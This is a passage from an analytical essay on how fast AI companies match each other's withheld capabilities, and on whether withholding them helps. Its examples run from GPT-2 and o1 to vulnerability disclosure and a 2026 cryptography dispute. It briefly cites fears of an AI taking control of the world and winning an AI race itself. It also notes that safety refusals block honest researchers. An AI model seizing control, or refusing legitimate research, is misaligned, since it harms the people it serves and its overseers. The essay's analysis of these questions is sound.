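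Gokaslan and Cohen replicated GPT-2 knowing that it worked, how large it was and roughly what to train it on. OpenAI had withheld only the finished model. The six months are therefore weak evidence of how long Gokaslan and Cohen would have needed to invent GPT-2 themselves.

OpenAI kept more to itself with o1, which it released as a preview on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning, which made it far better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It also published charts showing that results improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning. But it did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the raw chains of reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage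 as one of its reasons.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, with weights that anyone could download and a paper on its method. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek's paper describes a forerunner called R1-Zero, which learned without examples of reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek gave it problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it mainly for getting them right. Its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

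R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek worked out the main step by itself. DeepSeek had also published its form of reinforcement learning in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. But OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In a later version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. That text could have helped somewhat, but it wouldn't have contained o1's hidden reasoning.

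OpenAI's lead was also longer than four months. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, and in July 2024 that the company had renamed it Strawberry. That project led to o1. DeepSeek caught up about 14 months after the first report, and it had OpenAI's charts for the last four of those months.

Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It said that it did not plan to make the model generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access for defensive work to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

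The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By the end of April, the institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale and succeeded in two of ten. On the institute's hardest set of shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 69%. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so a rival had reached the same measured level within about three weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

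Three weeks is too little time to develop such a model in response to a competitor, so OpenAI must have been close already. Anthropic's restrictions may have kept Mythos Preview itself from attackers, but they could not keep its level of skill rare for long. The institute's tests cover only part of what either model could do, and Mythos Preview may have been better at finding unknown flaws in real software.

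### How far behind are the open models?

GPT-5.5 was a commercial product, and OpenAI could refuse a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone may download its trained parameters. People who want to keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available therefore also need to know how soon the best open-weight model will have it.

In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group, looked only at cybersecurity in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October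 2026).

The usual way to measure how many months an open model lags behind closed models is to find when a closed model first matched its test score. If the best open model scores 60 in December and a closed model first scored 60 in September, the lag is three months. The result depends on the choice of tests. Developers can train a model to do well on a well-known general index, and the longer lag in cybersecurity may mean that open models are further behind on tasks their developers have trained them for less.

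The lag also changes from day to day. Suppose a new open model arrives every four months and is always three months behind on its release date. By the day before the next release, it will be seven months behind, and the average lag will be five months. A lag measured soon after a strong release will therefore look unusually small.

For someone deciding whether to withhold a model, a larger problem is that these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. The missing time is easy to add if it is known:

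- lag behind the best unreleased model = lag behind the best public model + time between having a model and releasing it

If a company typically withholds its best model for three months, an open model that seems three months behind is six months behind. OpenAI withheld the full o1 model for nearly three months. It reported in September 2024 that the model scored 74% on the mathematics competition, but customers had only the weaker preview until December.

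In 2026 AI companies revealed that they had better models than the ones they sold. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described a result by an unreleased research version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved claim about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and the model raised that minimum to 67.2%.

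By September, Anthropic had an internal model that was better than even its Mythos line. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 made seven biology programs run up to 2.5 times faster, and that the internal model then made more than 30 programs about four times faster on average. The second effort may also have had more time and computing power, so the comparison is not an exact measure of the gap between the two models.

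Outsiders who compare one company's public model with another's private one can easily misjudge which company is ahead. On 16 October, Anthropic's internal model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Five days later, before Anthropic had told the public, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that Claude was perhaps not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model. That was a fair judgement of the Claude he could use.

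The public lag therefore underestimates how long a withheld model would stay ahead of open ones. It is an even poorer guide to the other leading companies, which have unreleased models of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same point on ETH on the same day, when no open model had publicly done anything comparable.

### How rivals catch up

| What a company held back | First announced | First match | Delay | Main route |
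|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months | Published method |
| Method behind o1 | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months, or about 14 from the first press report | Largely independent work, after a strong hint |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | About 3 weeks | Parallel development |
| Refutation of ETH | October 2026 | October 2026 | None | Parallel development |

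These four cases suggest that the leading companies match one another mainly by working on the same things at the same time. Smaller groups depend more on what the leaders publish or sell. The two patterns are hard to separate sharply, because most rivals use several routes at once and have reasons not to say which.

Rivals match a capability fastest when its method is published. According to Computational Complexity, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement about ETH. Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. None of them had refuted ETH in the previous 27 years, but now they could start from a finished argument. After DeepSeek published its R1 paper, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect within a few days, in a small model on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing.

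Knowing only that something is possible helps a rival less, but most announcements reveal more than that. Competitors could learn from OpenAI's charts for o1 that they should spend more computing on reinforcement learning and on thinking time, which ruled out many other explanations. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview too soon for any hint from the announcement to have mattered much.

Companies also train models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the mathematics competition. The same model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers written by R1. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of the same size on only 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model beat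 the preview of o1 on competition mathematics.

Distillation cannot fully explain how rivals catch up, since both experiments began with a capable model that someone else had trained at much greater expense. It also requires access to the stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, so the lag that Raschka measured may be small partly because developers copy closed models that are on sale. If a company kept its best model entirely to itself, rivals could not copy it this way, and open models would probably take longer to catch up than they do now.

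People who change jobs carry the kind of tacit knowledge that Collins studied in laser laboratories, and AI companies appear to value it highly. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including some who had worked on o1, for pay packages reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars or more. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Hiring staff from a leading company evidently does not bring instant parity, though Meta might have taken even longer without them.

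There is the least evidence about theft, because thieves hide it and victims may not notice or report it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese firms. The case is evidence that people try to steal the means of building AI, but not that any rival caught up as a result. Stealing a finished model's weights would have a far larger effect, since the thief would match the model as soon as the copy was running.

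### Compared with the maser

In several ways, a rival has an easier task now than Moscow had in 1951–54. In 1953 Columbia seems to have been the only laboratory close to a working maser. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the frontier, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. If one of them withholds a capability, the others are already working on much the same thing.

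AI companies also know what to aim for. They compete on public tests, and a conjecture like ETH had been a stated target since 1999, whereas hardly anyone wanted a maser before one existed. A company that sees a rival's score rise knows at least that a higher score is possible and roughly what kind of skill it requires.

The third advantage is that a model is a file, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it as well as its maker can. Every physicist who wanted a maser had to build one, even after reading Columbia's letter. Unlike a maser, a model on sale also produces material that competitors can use to train their own models.

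Published research also helps rivals, but perhaps less than it once did. Soviet physicists could read nearly everything American spectroscopists published. AI researchers share a large open literature and can examine open-weight models directly, but leading companies now keep many of their newest training methods secret. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have filled part of the gap by publishing their own methods.

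Cost, by contrast, makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Townes built his maser in a university laboratory with a postdoctoral fellow and a graduate student. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about a billion dollars. Few groups can spend that much, though followers often need less. DeepSeek put the computing for R1's extra training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. Those sums exclude failed experiments, salaries and buying the chips.

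Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of the radar tubes that Prokhorov's group could not get. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money. DeepSeek still matched o1, but it might have taken much longer to match a capability that required ten times as much computing. Chips matter less to a rival that only wants to run a model someone else has trained.

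On balance, rivals match AI capabilities much faster than they matched the maser. If they had only a 10% chance each year of matching a given capability, as Clancy supposes for an important idea, they would have about a 5% chance of matching it within six months. The chance that they would match GPT-2, o1 and Mythos Preview each within about that time would be roughly one in 7,000. However, Clancy's figure describes unannounced discoveries, and in all three of these cases the company had told its rivals what its model could do. ETH is the only example here of a match without an announcement of the result, from the ten days when OpenAI and Anthropic both kept quiet about it.

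## Is a delay worth having, and can withholding do more than delay?

The leading AI companies have recently matched one another's capabilities within weeks or months, so a company that withholds a capability on its own can expect only a short delay. Some people conclude that withholding it isn't worth the effort. Others answer that even a short delay can be useful, and that several groups acting together could achieve more than a delay.

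### The determinist case

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make an extreme version of the inevitability claim. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that had to decide whether to build AI agents that do whole jobs or tools that help workers. They call this a false choice. They argue that full automation will be worth so much more than tools that somebody will build it, and that they can decide only "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to wait for others". They have an interest in this conclusion, since they also think full automation will be good for people and end by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

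They argue that inventions have to come in a rough order because each has prerequisites. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. They add that an invention comes soon after it becomes possible, and their best example is the process for extracting aluminium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and separate the metal with an electric current. The world would therefore have lost almost nothing if Hall had kept his discovery secret.

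But Barnett and colleagues chose aluminium smelting, the telephone and the jet engine as examples because each was invented independently by more than one person. Hall and Héroult also could not have agreed to hold back, because they didn't know of each other, whereas the few companies that build frontier models know who their rivals are.

Barnett and colleagues also estimate, from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, that enough computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. But Nvidia's revenue depends on how many people want to train AI models. If the buyers had held back, the computing power would have come later too, so this prerequisite partly depended on buyers' decisions, which are supposed not to matter.

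Their other main evidence is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, currency and a professional army, in a society that had developed apart from Europe for over 10,000 years. But the Aztecs had no iron tools, guns or ocean-going ships, and the peoples of the region put wheels on small figurines but not on carts. Even if both societies would eventually have made the same things, the difference in timing helped determine which one conquered the other.

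Barnett and colleagues then list bans that failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In both cases people already had something to copy. These bans are good evidence that a technology is hard to contain once it is in use or in print, but much weaker evidence about one its inventors never released.

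They also mention Catholic monarchies that censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. The wider history of printing supports them less. The Ottoman Empire had no Turkish-language press until the 1720s, although it bordered countries full of printers. Historians disagree about how much the sultans forbade printing and how much people did not want it, but either way a rich and powerful state went without a very useful technology for nearly three centuries after Gutenberg.

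The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses his more careful version of determinism in *The future of humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, describes it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development efforts do not stop.

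This conjecture sets no deadline, and its strength depends on which efforts must not cease. If Bostrom means science as a whole, the conjecture rules out a world that keeps doing research but leaves one dangerous field alone for ever. If he means efforts in each field, it is close to a truism, since it allows people to avoid a technology by not working on it. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, because the order in which they arrive matters even if they all arrive in the end.

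### Technologies that people declined to develop

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, starts from the fear that someone will build a machine that takes control of the world and destroys humanity. One response is to build a safer machine first. Grace thinks that trying not to build such machines at all is at least worth considering while it is unclear how dangerous they would be.

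Whether this is realistic depends partly on whether people have ever turned down something valuable. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because of harm to others. This definition excludes technologies that were unprofitable or dangerous to the user, because dropping them for those reasons is not evidence of restraint.

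Nuclear power is a common example, but Barnett and colleagues reasonably object that a country that gives it up loses little, because it can burn coal or gas or build dams instead. The same objection applies to the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, because chemical companies could make substitutes. Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else does the same job.

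Nuclear weapons partly support the view that withheld capabilities are only delayed, since the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built the bomb within twenty years of the United States. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and only nine have it now. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began work towards a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built several and dismantled them. Some of the countries that abstained could rely on American protection, which partly substitutes for having a bomb. Still, dozens of governments that could afford this uniquely powerful weapon do not have it, partly because treaties, inspections and pressure from allies changed the consequences of building it.

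Human cloning is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain. They admit that it "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That answer is reasonable, but it narrows their claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Skill at designing pathogens, for example, would earn an AI company little money. Rivals would have no commercial reason to develop it, though they could still acquire it if it came with general ability in biology, as skill at hacking probably comes with skill at programming.

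Covid vaccine testing in 2020 comes closer to meeting their conditions. Researchers could have tested the vaccines faster by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. Several countries had the skill to do this, and every month saved would have been very valuable, but nobody tested a vaccine this way before the ordinary trials succeeded. However, the ordinary trials were a good substitute and took less than a year.

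Attempts to withhold weapons have had mixed results. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and no army is known to have used them widely since. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and later joined a treaty against them, but the Soviet Union signed the same treaty and secretly expanded its programme. An agreement is worth much less if the parties cannot check whether the others are keeping it.

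Biologists have made good use of a short delay. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their colleagues largely complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to work out safety rules, and then resumed the work. The pause gave them rules earlier than they would otherwise have had them, though it did not prevent genetic engineering and was not meant to.

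### How much difference does one group make?

A simple model shows why people who accept the same facts can disagree about whether to abstain. Suppose that m groups are working on a capability and that each succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, so that one group alone would need two years on average. If they work independently, their rates add up, and the expected wait until the first success is:

- 1 / (0.5 × m) years

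| Groups still working | Expected wait | Extra delay when one more group stops | Chance that someone succeeds within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 2 months | 86% |
| 3 | 8 months | 4 months | 78% |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 63% |
| 1 | 24 months | No limit | 39% |
| 0 | Never arrives | Not applicable | 0% |

A group that stops while three others carry on delays the capability by two months. If only one other group is working, stopping delays it by a year. If nobody else is working, the group's decision determines whether the capability arrives at all. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a prediction about what the other groups will decide, and they are making the same prediction about everyone else. If all four groups believe the prediction, they all carry on, which makes it true.

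The two-month figure applies to a group that stops before it has succeeded. A group that already has the capability could release it today, so withholding it causes a delay of the full eight months that the other three need. If the group's lead is so large that its rivals need a year of preparation before they have any chance of success, the delay is twenty months.

Withholding also slows rivals that have been copying the leader. Suppose each rival's rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 without the leader's papers and products. The three rivals would then need 40 months on average instead of eight. A public refusal could have the opposite effect, though. If a company announces that it could build something and won't, rivals learn that it is possible. If this raises their rates from 0.5 to 0.75, they need only 5.3 months on average, so the capability arrives sooner than if the company had quietly kept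 working alongside them.

Rivals may also imitate the restraint. The probability that nobody succeeds within a year is 14% if all four groups carry on and 22% if one stops alone. It rises to 52% if that group's example gives each of the other three an even chance of stopping. A government could slow every group at once without persuading any of them. Limiting the supply of chips, for instance, might halve all four rates, which would double the expected wait to a year, the same effect as two groups stopping.

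Whether rivals would follow an example depends on what they expect to win. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

Suppose that companies are selfish, that a successful launch is worth 100 to whoever gets there first, and that any launch has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 1,000. If nobody else would launch, launching is worth 80 − 200 = −120 on average, so a company does better by holding back. If a rival will launch regardless, the company faces the same risk of disaster either way. Staying out is then worth −200, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth 40 − 200 = −160, so the company races. Everyone holding back and everyone racing are therefore both stable outcomes, and which one occurs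 depends on what the companies believe about one another.

If the chance of disaster is only 5%, launching alone is worth 95 − 50 = 45, so a selfish company launches even when all the others hold back. An agreement to hold back would then need inspections and penalties. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is therefore about how likely a disaster is, although people often argue as if it were about whether cooperation is possible.

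### What defenders did with the time

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Anthropic's Project Glasswing makes it possible to estimate how fast some of this preparation goes. The project began when the company restricted Mythos Preview in April, and its partners use Anthropic's models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source programs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published counts for November.

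| Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between those dates, while Anthropic sent them about 21 reports a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the reports already waiting, even if no more arrived. They would patch about 200 flaws during a two-month delay and about 800 during an eight-month delay.

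The security firm VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did, using Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By his count, about 4% have a fix, compared with 12% by Anthropic's.

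Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of numbers and found both correct. Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure is the better measure of what the delay achieved, because a patch protects the people who install it whatever the flaw's status in the ledger.

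Both counts omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own software, and those fixes could be the project's largest benefit. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement for its products.

Anthropic did not answer Poireault's request for comment before publication, but in October it had already explained part of the problem in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, and its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. The company began offering maintainers a scanner they could use themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who wanted everything.

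This moved some of the checking to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Curl is only one project, and external security firms confirmed 94% of the findings Anthropic had them review, but every false report takes up a maintainer's time.

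AI has so far helped more with finding flaws than with repairing them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Companies have since released better models, but if this is still roughly true, paying for more skilled maintainers might add more to the value of a delay than lengthening it would.

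While a report waits, someone else may find the same flaw. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Garrity had warned that outsiders would find flaws before Anthropic's reports led to fixes, and sees the rise as confirmation. The rise is suggestive but not conclusive, because a duplicate can also be a flaw that Anthropic's own scans reported twice.

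Anthropic seems to worry about rediscovery too. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it shortened its disclosure window, the time before it publishes a flaw's details, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to the growing chance that others will find the same flaws with AI. If the annual chance of rediscovery were 10%, someone else would find a flaw within 90 days less than 3% of the time, which would hardly justify a shorter window. If it were 90%, the chance would be 43% over 90 days and 17% over 30.

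### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Cryptography differs from ordinary software because a replacement for the threatened systems already exists. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling US officials since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

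On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked for a pause in cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further research limited to a small team that would work closely with it. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). So outsiders do not know exactly what it requested.

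In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They announced no pause, but were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

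The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the 2012 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

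OpenAI and Anthropic both made such discoveries, which is some evidence for her view. But the companies have not revealed whether they found the same weaknesses, or how far apart in time they found them. Both are also American and at the frontier, so their results cannot show how soon a laboratory elsewhere would succeed. Schneier (2026), in *AI's Cryptography Breakthroughs Present a Danger—and an Opportunity*, adds that pauses are no solution because smaller open models are only a few months behind.

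That is probably right about a pause by two companies. Code-breaking can give a government a large advantage quickly and in secret, so it meets the conditions under which Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail. Foreign intelligence agencies would not join a pause, and nobody could verify it if they did. A pause could still slow anyone relying on stolen or copied American work, which is what the intelligence officials reportedly feared.

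Schneier believes one of the new attacks concerns elliptic-curve algorithms, which protect much internet traffic and many blockchains. He points to evidence that the NSA knew of this type of attack a decade ago. If he is right, the idea stayed out of public view for about ten years, until AI companies found it too. But the companies have not named any algorithm, so his account is uncertain.

Even a few months would be useful here, because the defence is already known. A bank can switch to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics, without learning how the old kind fails, whereas a maintainer must know where a software flaw is to repair it. The companies could therefore give a useful warning while keeping their methods secret. They have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

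Most organisations will take longer. Schneier recalls that companies such as Microsoft needed a decade to replace MD5, an older security algorithm. Switching also does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and may decrypt later. At most, a delay gives some of those secrets time to go out of date.

### What withholding costs

Outsiders cannot check a withheld result. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them was fairly safe.

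*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes how outsiders can check such work. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtle speed-up like the one for AES is harder to verify, and even a machine-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Nobody outside can do this for the December findings. On the day of the announcement, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat in its own statement, but in a joint statement with the other two agencies it found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Someone who runs a hospital network cannot judge which statement to believe or which systems to replace first.

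Safeguards can hinder defenders too. Schneier explains that cryptographers trust an algorithm because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. An honest researcher who wants to test a widely used system needs much the same help from a model as an attacker does, so a model that refuses the attacker will often refuse the researcher. Secrecy hindered GCHQ in a similar way, since its mathematicians missed digital signatures and nobody outside could point out the idea to them.

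Barnett and colleagues argue that delaying AI also delays medical cures that could extend billions of lives, which is a reason to speed AI up. This is a strong argument against a long slowdown of all AI if you share their optimism about its benefits and their lack of worry about disaster. It is a much weaker argument against withholding a method of breaking encryption, because that method wouldn't cure anyone.

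Secrecy also leaves the decision with very few people. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He considers this smart and proactive, and he may be right, but only organisations that officials choose to tell can use the extra time to prepare.
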